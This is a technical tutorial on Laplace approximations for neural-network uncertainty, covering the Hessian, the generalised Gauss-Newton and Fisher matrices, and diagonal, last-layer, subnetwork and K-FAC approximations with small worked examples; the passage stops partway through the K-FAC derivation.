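# Hessian-based curvature estimates for neural-network uncertainty: cost, accuracy and scaling to large models

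## What does the curvature of the loss say about a network's uncertainty?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The result is one setting of the weights, which gives one answer for each new input. That answer doesn't show how firmly the examples determined the weights. For example, two weights may both end training at 0.7, even though thousands of examples rule out any other value for the first and the second never affected the output on any example.

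The curvature of the loss indicates how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. The loss, which training reduces, measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the examples. If a small change to a weight raises the loss steeply, few other values fit the data, but if the loss stays flat, many values fit as well and predictions that depend on that weight are uncertain. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights, and it measures how fast the loss rises around its lowest point. The Laplace approximation, which goes back to a 1774 memoir by Pierre-Simon Laplace, converts this matrix into a probability distribution over the weights, which is then used to compute error bars on the network's predictions.

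### Training as a search for the most probable weights

Write all the weights as one long vector θ and the network's output at input x as f(x, θ). For a dataset D of inputs xₙ with labels yₙ, the usual training loss is

L(θ) = Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ) + (τ/2)‖θ‖²

The sum adds up the errors on the examples. In regression, where the output is a number, ℓ is typically half the squared error. In classification, it is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The last term is weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and τ sets its strength.

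Both terms of the loss are also negative logarithms of probabilities. Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the label by definition. Half the squared error is, up to a constant, the negative log-probability of a label that equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Weight decay is, again up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density that gives each weight mean zero and variance 1/τ. This density is called a prior because it describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The inverse of a variance is called a precision, so τ is the prior precision.

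The loss L(θ) is the sum of the negative log probability of the training data and the negative log prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies these two probabilities, so exp(−L(θ)) is proportional to the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data and the prior. The weights with the lowest loss therefore have the highest posterior probability and are called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone who has trained a network with weight decay already has a MAP estimate, even if they never thought of the training as Bayesian.

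A full Bayesian prediction goes further than the MAP estimate. It averages over every setting of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | f(x, θ)) p(θ | D) dθ

Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of predictions across plausible weights. It comes from limited knowledge of the weights, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, such as measurement error or blur that makes a photograph impossible to label, and more examples of the same kind don't reduce it. Curvature is informative about epistemic uncertainty. A network can learn to estimate aleatoric uncertainty by outputting a noise level with each prediction. Far from the training data, though, that noise level is an extrapolation like any other output, and it can be smallest where there were no training examples.

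### The Laplace approximation

For a neural network nobody can compute the integral above exactly, because the posterior is a complicated function of a great many variables. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian in its place. The derivation starts from the trained weights θ₀ and expands the loss around them to second order:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀ(θ − θ₀) + ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀA(θ − θ₀)

Here g is the gradient of the loss at θ₀ and A is the matrix of its second derivatives there. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the middle term drops out. The first term is a constant. Negating what remains and exponentiating it gives

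p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−½(θ − θ₀)ᵀA(θ − θ₀))

A Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ has a density proportional to exp(−½(θ − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(θ − m)). Matching the two expressions gives a mean of θ₀ and a covariance of A⁻¹. Weight decay contributes exactly τ to every diagonal entry of A and nothing elsewhere. If H stands for the curvature of the error term alone and I for the identity matrix, then

Σ = (H + τI)⁻¹

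Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) follow the same steps in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*. Derivations that start from the log-posterior instead of the loss have a minus sign in front of the second derivatives, because the loss is the negative of the log-posterior.

The derivation makes two assumptions that may not hold for real networks. The first is that training reached a minimum. It usually stops short of one, so H may have directions of negative curvature, which is one reason most methods use a close relative of H that has none. Another obstacle is size, as H has one entry for every pair of weights. The second assumption is that the terms beyond the quadratic one are negligible. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) notes that the Gaussian shape comes from cutting off the expansion, and that the result is a local estimate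 around one trained solution, while the true posterior may well have several separate peaks. Daxberger and colleagues accept this but doubt that it matters much. In their experiments, a Gaussian around one peak was competitive with methods that explore several.

The link between curvature and uncertainty is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of H, the perpendicular directions in which the loss curves independently. Along an eigenvector with curvature λᵢ, the Laplace variance is 1/(λᵢ + τ), as *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) shows. With τ = 1, a direction of curvature 999 has variance 0.001, while a flat direction has variance 1, a thousand times more. The flat directions therefore supply most of the covariance, even though the steep ones dominate the Hessian. Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational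 Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, treat this as the central difficulty of approximating the inverse, because an approximation that keeps only the steep directions and gives the rest zero variance implies certainty about directions it never explored.

### From uncertain weights to uncertain predictions

A distribution over weights is of little use until it becomes a distribution over outputs. The direct way is to draw many sets of weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each and look at the spread. The alternative is to replace the network with its first-order expansion in the weights:

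f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at the input x, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. The expanded network is linear in its weights but remains as nonlinear as before in its input. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is again Gaussian, so the output has mean f(x, θ₀), the ordinary prediction, and covariance

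V(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

For a regression network, a new label also carries noise of variance σ², so its total variance is V(x) + σ², where V(x) is the epistemic part and σ² the aleatoric part. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, give the same formula for the output's covariance and report that earlier work found linearised predictions better in practice than sampled ones.

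For a network with one output, the formula is a sum of terms (J(x)uᵢ)²/(λᵢ + τ) over the eigenvectors uᵢ of H. The numerator measures how strongly the prediction at x depends on the direction uᵢ, and the denominator measures how well the data determine that direction. A test input therefore gets a large variance only when its prediction depends on flat directions, which the training data determine poorly.

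Influence functions use the same inverse to estimate how retraining without one training example would change a prediction. The estimate is the product of the gradient of the prediction, the matrix (H + τI)⁻¹ and the gradient of the loss on that example.

### An example with two weights

Suppose the linear model f(x, θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is trained on nine observations, all at the input (1, 0), with labels that average 2. The label noise has variance 1, and the prior precision is 1.

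At that input the second weight has no effect, so each observation adds ½(y − θ₁)² to the loss. Its second derivative with respect to θ₁ is 1, and all second derivatives involving θ₂ are 0. Nine observations therefore give H = diag(9, 0). Adding the prior precision gives diag(10, 1), and inverting that gives the covariance diag(0.1, 1). The MAP estimate is θ₁ = 18/10 = 1.8, slightly below the average label because weight decay pulls it towards zero, and θ₂ = 0.

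In a linear model, the Jacobian is the input. At (1, 0) the model predicts 1.8 with variance 0.1. At (0, 1) it predicts 0 with variance 1, the same as under the prior. With the noise included, a new label has variance 1.1 at the first input and 2 at the second. Ninety more observations at (1, 0) would reduce the variance there to 0.01 but leave the variance at (0, 1) at 1, whereas one observation at (0, 1) would halve it. The Laplace approximation equals the true posterior here because the model's loss is exactly quadratic, but it does not in a real network.

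The example also shows the effect of the prior precision. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 barely changes the variance at (1, 0), from 0.10 to 0.11, but raises the variance at (0, 1) from 1 to 10. The prior precision has little effect in directions that the data determine, but it alone sets the variance in directions that they do not, so the size of the error bar far from the data depends largely on a number that somebody chose.

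Strictly, that number should be the weight decay from training. Kristiadi and colleagues describe a different custom: practitioners keep the trained weights and tune the prior precision afterwards, as a dial for the uncertainty alone. Some pick the value that gives the best predictions on held-out data. Others maximise the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model as a whole assigns to the training data. The Laplace approximation supplies an estimate of it:

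log p(D) ≈ log p(D, θ₀) − ½ log det((H + τI)/2π)

The first term rewards a good fit with weights that are plausible under the prior, and the second penalizes weights that the data had to fix precisely. In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) reported a good correlation between the evidence and performance on new data, provided that the model suited the problem.

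In the two-weight model, the evidence peaks at a prior precision of about 0.26, which raises the variance at (0, 1) from 1 to 3.9. The nine labels contain no information about θ₂ and affect its variance only because both weights share one prior precision. The labels indicate that θ₁ is fairly large, which lowers the shared precision and so raises the variance of θ₂. The same thing happens on a larger scale in a network with millions of weights.

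A related weakness is that the curvature depends partly on how the function is parameterized, so two networks that compute the same function can have different error bars. Kristiadi and colleagues add hidden units to a trained network, with some of the connecting weights set to zero so that the outputs stay exactly the same for every input. The new weights still change the Hessian, and with it the Laplace uncertainty. They use this effect constructively, training the added units to produce high uncertainty on unusual inputs and low uncertainty on familiar ones.

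### Softer class probabilities

A two-class classifier has one raw output, called a logit, which the logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) converts to a probability. The Laplace approximation gives the logit a Gaussian distribution with mean m = f(x, θ₀) and variance v = V(x). The Bayesian prediction is the average of σ over that Gaussian.

This average has no closed form, but a near neighbour does. The probit function, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, has almost the same S-shape as the logistic function once its input is multiplied by √(π/8), and its average over a Gaussian is another probit function. Substituting one curve for the other and back again gives

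p(y = 1 | x, D) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

The variance shrinks the logit towards zero, which moves the probability towards one half. A logit of 2 with no variance gives a probability of 0.88. A variance of 1 lowers this to 0.84, and a variance of 10 lowers it to 0.71. The logit never changes sign, so the predicted class stays the same. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, called this effect "moderation" and found that it improved the classifier's performance. With more than two classes, one can draw logits from the Gaussian and average the resulting probabilities, or use a generalised form of the probit formula.

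Daxberger and colleagues measured the effect on image classifiers, using a Laplace approximation over the weights of the final layer only. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, then tested on images from other datasets that belonged to none of those categories. The approximation lowered the average probability of the top class on these unfamiliar images from 76.1% to 69.0%. In this test, it hardly improved the network's ability to distinguish them from familiar images. The chance that a familiar image receives higher confidence than an unfamiliar one went from 92.1% to 92.2%, which is within the margin of error.

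### How to score an uncertainty estimate

Researchers cannot observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they score the predicted probabilities against the actual outcomes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p(y | x) over test examples, where y is the true answer; lower is better. In a two-class problem, a classifier that gives one class a probability of 0.88 scores 0.13 if that class is correct and 2.13 if the other is. If the probability is softened to 0.71, the scores are 0.34 and 1.24. The softer forecast therefore has the better average only if the network is right less than about 80% of the time on such inputs. A variance that is too large worsens the NLL, as does one that is too small.

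Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a network assigns 90% confidence to its predictions on a hundred images and gets eighty right, that bin has a gap of 0.10. Lower is better, but a useless classifier can also have a low ECE. On a balanced two-class problem, a classifier that always gives 50% confidence scores zero. This is a good reason to report NLL as well.

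Both scores depend on the quality of the curvature and on everything else in the pipeline, particularly the tuning of the prior precision. Weber and colleagues fitted a small network to noisy samples of a sine wave and kept the full curvature matrix and the linearised predictions fixed. The NLL still ranged from 0.51 to 1.44, depending on how they chose the prior precision and whether they also adjusted the noise level. This was one toy problem meant to demonstrate their software, but the spread is large enough to make any comparison of curvature methods suspect if their tuning differs.

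To isolate the error in the curvature, one can compare an approximate predictive distribution with the exact one and leave the labels out of it. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. For two Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂ it is

KL = ½ [log(v₂/v₁) + (v₁ + (m₁ − m₂)²)/v₂ − 1]

Suppose an approximation gives a variance of 0.1 at the input (0, 1) of the two-weight model, where the exact value is 1. The KL divergence is 3.35 with the exact distribution first and 0.70 in the opposite order, so putting the exact distribution first penalizes false confidence more heavily. Fifen and colleagues use KL divergence in this way, alongside NLL and ECE, on an image classifier with 11,878 weights, which is small enough to compute the exact Laplace posterior. A divergence near zero shows that the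 approximation has reproduced that posterior, while NLL and ECE assess whether the posterior itself is any good.

### From MacKay to software libraries

MacKay's 1992 papers brought the Laplace approximation to neural networks, providing error bars on weights and outputs and a Bayesian way to set the weight decay. Networks were then small enough to use the full Hessian. As they grew, the method fell behind alternatives such as deep ensembles, which train several networks and compare their predictions.

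Interest returned when research on optimisation produced compact approximations of curvature. *A Scalable Laplace Approximation for Neural Networks* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) builds a Laplace posterior from one of these, which writes each layer's share of the matrix as a product of two small matrices. The method needs no change to training, so it works on networks already in use. In their experiments, it gave better uncertainty estimates than a diagonal version, which ignores all interactions between weights, and dropout, which switches off random units at prediction time.

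Three years later Daxberger and colleagues argued that misconceptions were holding the method back. People believed that it required too much computation, was hard to implement and was bound to give inferior results. Daxberger and colleagues released a library, laplace, that adds the approximation to an existing PyTorch network in a few lines of code. By default, it treats only the weights of the final layer as uncertain and leaves every other weight at its trained value.

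## Which matrix stands in for the Hessian, and what is lost?

The Laplace covariance (H + τI)⁻¹ is valid only if H + τI is positive definite. If training stops short of a minimum, the data term may curve downwards by more than τ in some direction, which then gets a negative variance. Most methods therefore replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which drops a part of the Hessian that is not always negligible. Dropping it also amounts to treating the network as linear in its weights, which affects the predictions.

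### A network with two weights in sequence

The network f = w₁w₂x is about the smallest that is not linear in its weights. With one training example, x = 1 with target 1, and half the squared error as the loss, the data term is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Its second derivative is w₂² with respect to w₁ and w₁² with respect to w₂, and the mixed second derivative is 2w₁w₂ − 1.

At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the Hessian has 0.25 in both diagonal entries and −0.5 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are −0.25 along (1, 1) and 0.75 along (1, −1). Adding a prior precision of 1 masks the negative curvature, because −0.25 + 1 is positive. With a prior precision of 0.1, the variance along (1, 1) is 1/(−0.15), or about −6.7, which is meaningless.

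The difficulty can remain even at a minimum. With a weight decay of 0.75, training this network ends at w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. There, H + 0.75·I is a valid inverse covariance, with eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5. But many practitioners choose a new prior precision after training, and any value below 0.25 makes the covariance invalid again.

### The Hessian as a sum of two matrices

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule splits its second derivatives into two sums. For training example n, let Jₙ be the Jacobian, gₙ the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and Λₙ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

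H = Σₙ JₙᵀΛₙJₙ + Σₙ Σₖ gₙₖ ∇²fₖ(xₙ, θ) = G + R

The first sum, G, is the GGN. It contains the curvature of the loss function and only first derivatives of the network. The second sum, R, multiplies the gradient for each output k by the network's second derivatives. For half the squared error, Λ is 1 and g is the residual f − y. For cross-entropy, Λ = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities that the softmax function computes from the logits, and g is p minus a vector with a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere.

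*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) equivalently defines the GGN as the Hessian obtained by replacing the network with its first-order expansion in the weights and keeping the loss function unchanged. The expansion is linear in the weights, so it has no second derivatives and R disappears.

The GGN has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the outputs, as both of these losses are. For any direction v, the curvature vᵀGv is a sum of terms (Jₙv)ᵀΛₙ(Jₙv), none of which is negative. R can have negative eigenvalues, and it contains the network's second derivatives, which Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, describe as infeasible to compute in practice.

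In the two-weight network, R has zeros on the diagonal and the residual, w₁w₂ − 1, off it. All the matrices share the same two eigenvectors, so their curvatures add directly:

| Matrix | At (0.5, 0.5), along (1, 1) | At (0.5, 0.5), along (1, −1) | At (1, 1), along (1, 1) | At (1, 1), along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGN | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Hessian | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |

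At w₁ = w₂ = 1 the network fits its example perfectly, and the Hessian and the GGN agree. Both are flat in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other equally, because this leaves the product unchanged to first order. At w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, the GGN is positive semi-definite, so adding weight decay gives a valid covariance, but it ranks the two directions in the wrong order. It has more curvature when both weights rise together, whereas the Hessian has more when one rises and the other falls. With the weight decay of 0.75 that makes this point a minimum, the linearised prediction at x = 1 has a variance of 1.0 under the Hessian and 0.4 under the GGN, so the GGN's error bar is too narrow by the Hessian's standard.

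### When the dropped part is small

R contains the output gradients as factors, so it shrinks as the fit improves. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the gap between H and G by the total size of the output gradients times a constant that measures how strongly the network curves in its weights. In the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), the total is 0.75 and the constant is 1, and R reaches the bound exactly. Immer and colleagues find this justification for replacing H with G unsatisfactory, because a network with no error on any training example is unrealistic and would be overfitting.

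In classification, a good fit does not by itself make R small relative to G, because both shrink at about the same rate. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the output gradient, which scales R, has size 0.01, and the curvature of the loss, p(1 − p), which scales G, is 0.0099. R may still do little harm if it is small next to the prior precision, since the covariance depends on the sum of G, R and the prior precision.

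R also becomes small in very wide networks. Under some assumptions about initialization, and with a small enough learning rate, such a network stays close to its first-order expansion throughout training, so its second derivatives are close to zero. This is the neural tangent kernel regime.

Many networks use piecewise-linear activation functions, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) point out that R is zero within each layer of these networks but not between layers. Their example is the network w₂·ReLU(w₁x). Its output is linear in w₂, and linear in w₁ as long as the ReLU's input keeps the same sign, so each weight's own second derivative is zero. The mixed derivative is not zero, because changing w₁ changes the effect of w₂. For positive weights and inputs, this is the two-weight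 network above.

For ReLU networks, the Hessian and the GGN have identical blocks for each layer, so a method that keeps only these blocks and ignores interactions between layers loses nothing by using the GGN. R also has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Unless R is zero, it therefore adds negative curvature in some directions and positive curvature in others, as in the table.

Smooth activation functions such as tanh also leave R non-zero within layers, so Hong and colleagues chose tanh for their experiments on small networks. Even with tanh, replacing the Hessian with the GGN usually caused only a small part of the total approximation error. They nevertheless caution that the preference for the GGN comes from research on optimisation, where numerical stability matters most. R can contain useful information for tasks that need the full Hessian, such as influence functions.

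### Why the GGN is also the Fisher matrix

The GGN has a second interpretation that makes it cheaper to estimate. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients, with the labels drawn from the network's own predictions:

F = Σₙ E[∇ℓₙ ∇ℓₙᵀ], with y drawn from p(y | f(xₙ, θ))

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is Jₙᵀgₙ. The Jacobian does not depend on the label, so the expectation over labels applies only to gₙgₙᵀ, and the Fisher matrix is F = Σₙ JₙᵀE[gₙgₙᵀ]Jₙ. This equals the GGN if E[ggᵀ] = Λ.

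For squared loss, a label sampled from the model is the output f plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The gradient f − y is the negative of that noise, so its average square is 1, which equals Λ. For cross-entropy with two classes of probability 0.8 and 0.2, the gradient for the first logit is −0.2 if the label is the first class and 0.8 if it is the second. Its average square is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which equals p(1 − p). The same calculation with any number of classes gives diag(p) − ppᵀ.

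For any probability model, the expected second derivative of the negative log-likelihood equals the expected outer product of its gradients. For these two losses, the second derivative with respect to the outputs is also the same for every label, so taking the expectation doesn't change it, and the GGN equals the Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues show that this equality holds more generally when the labels follow an exponential-family distribution and the network outputs that distribution's natural parameters. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives a similar short proof.

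The GGN and the Fisher matrix can differ. If a regression network outputs both a mean and the logarithm of its noise variance, the second derivatives of its loss with respect to those outputs depend on the label. The loss is also not convex in the two outputs, so its GGN can have negative eigenvalues, while its Fisher matrix cannot.

The Fisher matrix also measures how much a change in the weights alters the predicted probabilities. For a small change Δ, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the training inputs is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. The observed labels do not appear in this formula. With the trained weights held fixed, replacing every label would leave the GGN unchanged and change the Hessian only through R. In the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), changing the target from 1 to 0.25 would make the Hessian equal to the GGN.

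### Sampled labels and observed labels

Computing the Fisher exactly takes one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients) per output for each example, which is slow for a classifier with thousands of classes. The Monte Carlo estimate replaces the expectation with an average over a few labels drawn at random from the network's prediction. Dangel and colleagues call the resulting gradients "would-be gradients" because the labels are hypothetical. In the example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the true value is 0.16, and one draw gives an estimate of 0.04 or 0.64. A single draw is noisy but right on average, and the noise partly cancels over many examples.

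The empirical Fisher uses the observed labels instead:

F̃ = Σₙ ∇ℓₙ ∇ℓₙᵀ, with y = yₙ

Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher is not an estimate of the Fisher, despite its name and similar formula, because it uses the observed labels instead of labels sampled from the model. The two matrices agree only if the observed labels occur as often as the network predicts. Suppose a two-class network gives each of a hundred training images a probability of 0.99 for class A. If ninety-nine are A and one is not, the average squared gradient with respect to the class A logit is 0.0099, the same as the Fisher value. If the network has memorised its training set and all hundred are A, the average is 0.0001, about a hundred times too small.

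For squared loss, the empirical Fisher is the GGN with each example weighted by its squared residual, so it can make the variance too large when the model fits well and too small when it fits badly. The two-weight network has no residual at w₁ = w₂ = 1, so its empirical Fisher is zero. With a prior precision of 1, the variance at x = 1 is then 2, as if there had been no data, whereas the GGN gives 0.67. In the linear model with nine observations from the previous section, the variance at the observed input was 0.1. If the labels lay a typical distance of 3 from the prediction, the empirical Fisher would be 81 instead of 9, and the variance would fall to about 0.012.

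One argument for the empirical Fisher is that it satisfies the formal definition of a GGN. This is true, because the definition allows more than one way to split the loss into an outer and an inner function. If the outer function is the negative logarithm and the inner function is the entire mapping from parameters to the probability of the observed label, the formula gives the empirical Fisher. But Kunstner and colleagues point out that the GGN is a good approximation only when the gradient of the outer function is small, and the gradient of −log b is never zero for a probability b. They propose a stricter definition that excludes this split.

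The other argument is that the empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher near a minimum. Kunstner and colleagues show that this requires both a model that can represent the true label distribution and enough data to find it. Large networks may satisfy the first condition, but they can fit their training data almost perfectly, which drives the individual gradients towards zero. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good approximation either. In logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong for misspecified models with at least 85% accuracy but close to the Fisher for a well-specified model with 73%.

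Methods based on the empirical Fisher have still worked well for training networks. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this is because the matrix measures gradient noise, which helps an optimiser choose its steps. That would not help a Laplace approximation, which needs curvature. The empirical Fisher also saves no computation, since a single sampled label per example gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of work.

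### What papers and libraries use

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) is the usual substitute for the Hessian in work on uncertainty. *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that Gauss-Newton has long been the most popular way to avoid the computation the Hessian requires, and *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the GGN in a study of linearised Laplace.

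The laplace library computes the exact GGN by default, can use sampled labels instead, and provides the empirical Fisher separately. By default, it uses curvlinops, another PyTorch library, for the calculation. According to the documentation page *Linear operators*, the GGN in curvlinops is also exact unless the user asks for sampling. For K-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation that Ritter and colleagues used, and for a refinement called EK-FAC, curvlinops draws one label per data point by default, so the matrix depends slightly on the random seed. The user can switch either one to the exact or the empirical version.

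Inconsistent terminology makes papers harder to compare. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix that machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, because it averages over observed inputs. Some machine-learning papers use "the Fisher" for the matrix computed with observed labels, which others in the field call the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues also found third-party versions of K-FAC that used observed labels, although the original method samples labels from the model. Readers can tell which matrix a paper used by checking where the labels came from.

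### Linearised curvature and linearised predictions

Immer and colleagues treat the GGN as a change to the model, because R is exactly zero for a network that is linear in its weights. On this view, using the GGN replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights, and the Laplace posterior belongs to that linear model. Predictions should then come from the linear model too, since drawing weights from this posterior and running the original network with them combines the posterior of one model with the outputs of another.

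The two-weight network at w₁ = w₂ = 1 shows how much this can matter. With a prior precision of 1, the GGN posterior has a standard deviation of 1 along the flat direction (1, −1). A step of that size changes the weights to about 1.71 and 0.29. The linear model still outputs 1 at x = 1, which matches the training example, but the original network outputs 0.5. Averaged over the whole posterior, the original network's output is 0.67, even though the trained weights fit the example exactly. Immer and colleagues also report such underfitting on real datasets, and found that linearised predictions largely removed it.

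The argument establishes consistency, which is a weaker property than accuracy. It doesn't show that the linear model resembles the network far from the trained weights, and it applies only to the GGN and its approximations. Using the exact Hessian would avoid the mismatch between models but bring back the problem of negative curvature.

The linear model also helps when training stopped too early, because its loss is convex in the weights and an optimiser can find its true minimum. Immer and colleagues call this step refinement. It could improve performance in small-scale experiments, but it took more computation, and they used the unrefined posterior for larger networks.

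*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, traces the underfitting to a mismatch between the shape of the Gaussian and the weight changes that leave the network's function unchanged. As an alternative to linearising the predictions, it corrects the shape of the posterior so that the original network can make them.

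## How is the matrix simplified so that it can be stored and inverted?

The GGN has no negative curvature, but it is as large as the Hessian. A network with a million weights, small by current standards, has a GGN with a trillion entries. The work of inverting a matrix also grows with the cube of its width. Practical methods therefore use a simplified version. Some ignore most interactions between weights, some treat only a few weights as uncertain, and others build each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices.

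Flat directions contribute most of the covariance, so an approximation can match the GGN closely and still give poor error bars. The small examples below therefore compare variances as well as curvatures.

### Keeping only the diagonal

The crudest approximation keeps the diagonal of the GGN and sets the other entries to zero. Diagonal entry i is the sum, over the training examples, of the expected squared derivative of the loss with respect to weight i, with labels drawn from the network's predictions. Inverting the matrix takes only division, and weight i gets a variance of 1/(Gᵢᵢ + τ). Sampling from the posterior means adding independent Gaussian noise with that variance to each trained weight.

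The diagonal approximation ignores that weights can compensate for each other. Take the linear model θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ with a prior precision of 1, and suppose all nine observations are at the input (1, 1). The data determine the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but not the difference, and every entry of the GGN is 9. The exact variance of the prediction is 0.11 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1). The diagonal approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.1, so the prediction has a variance of 0.2 at both inputs, which is almost double the exact value at (1, 1) and a tenth of it at (1, −1), where there are no data.

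The diagonal formula never overestimates the variance of an individual weight. It gives the variance the weight would have if every other weight were fixed, and uncertainty in the other weights never reduces that variance. In the example, θ₁ has an exact variance of 0.53, but the diagonal formula gives 0.1.

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent et al., 2018) explains that a diagonal approximation measures curvature correctly along the axes of the individual weights, but those axes can lie far from the matrix's eigenvectors, which include the directions of largest and smallest curvature.

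### Treating only some of the weights as uncertain

Last-layer Laplace keeps the trained values of all weights except those in the final layer. The rest of the network then acts as a fixed function φ(x), which converts an input into a list of features, and the output is Wφ(x). For a regression network with one output and a noise variance of 1, the GGN of the final layer is Σₙφ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ, and the variance of the prediction is

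V(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (Σₙ φ(xₙ)φ(xₙ)ᵀ + τI)⁻¹ φ(x)

The last-layer method is ordinary Bayesian linear regression on learned features. Daxberger and colleagues point out that the Hessian equals the GGN and linearised predictions are exact, because the output is linear in the last-layer weights W. Sampling also takes little compute, because the network computes the features only once per input, regardless of the number of samples of W. With many classes, even the last layer's matrix can be large, so the laplace library combines the last-layer method with K-FAC by default.

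The last-layer method leaves out all uncertainty about the features, so an unusual input gets a small variance if its features resemble those of the training examples. In the two-weight network w₁w₂x at w₁ = w₂ = 1, with one training example at x = 1 and a prior precision of 1, the linearised variance at x = 1 is 0.67 when both weights are uncertain and 0.5 when only w₂ is. For a given GGN and prior precision, fixing some of the weights never increases the linearised variance, but retuning the prior precision afterwards can widen the error bars again.

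Subnetwork Laplace selects a limited number of weights from anywhere in the network, keeps the full curvature matrix among them and holds the other weights fixed. The matrix is small enough to invert directly. To draw a sample, the method computes the Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ equals the precision matrix, and adds L⁻ᵀε to the selected weights, where ε is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

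The usual criterion for choosing the weights is that the subnetwork's posterior should be as close as possible to the full one, but comparing every subset is infeasible. If the weights are assumed to be independent, the criterion reduces to selecting those with the largest variances. In the first section's linear model, where the variances were 0.1 and 1, a subnetwork of one weight would keep θ₂. The predictive variance at (0, 1) would stay at 1, while at (1, 0) it would fall from 0.1 to 0.

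Exact variances require inverting the full matrix, so in practice they are estimated with a cruder method, such as the diagonal approximation. If all weights share one prior precision, the rule then selects the weights with the least curvature. A weight that feeds a unit no training example activates has zero curvature, so it is among the first selected, even if future inputs activate that unit.

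### Deriving K-FAC for one layer

K-FAC includes every weight and keeps the interactions within each layer in compressed form. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced it to speed up training.

In a layer that computes s = Wa, a is the vector of activations entering the layer and s is the output before any activation function. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to s, whereas in the previous section it was the gradient with respect to the network's final output. The weight Wᵢⱼ contributes Wᵢⱼaⱼ to sᵢ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The gradient with respect to W is therefore the outer product gaᵀ.

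The curvature matrix needs this gradient as a vector. Stacking the columns of gaᵀ gives a ⊗ g, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. For two matrices, A ⊗ B is the large matrix in which each entry Aᵢⱼ is replaced by the block AᵢⱼB. The outer product of the stacked gradient with itself also splits into two parts:

(a ⊗ g)(a ⊗ g)ᵀ = aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ

The layer's block of the Fisher matrix, which equals the GGN for the usual losses, is N times the average of this expression, where N is the number of training examples and the average also runs over labels drawn from the model:

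G_layer = N · E[aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ]

Up to this point the calculation is exact. The sum of N Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, however, so storing it would require the whole block. K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

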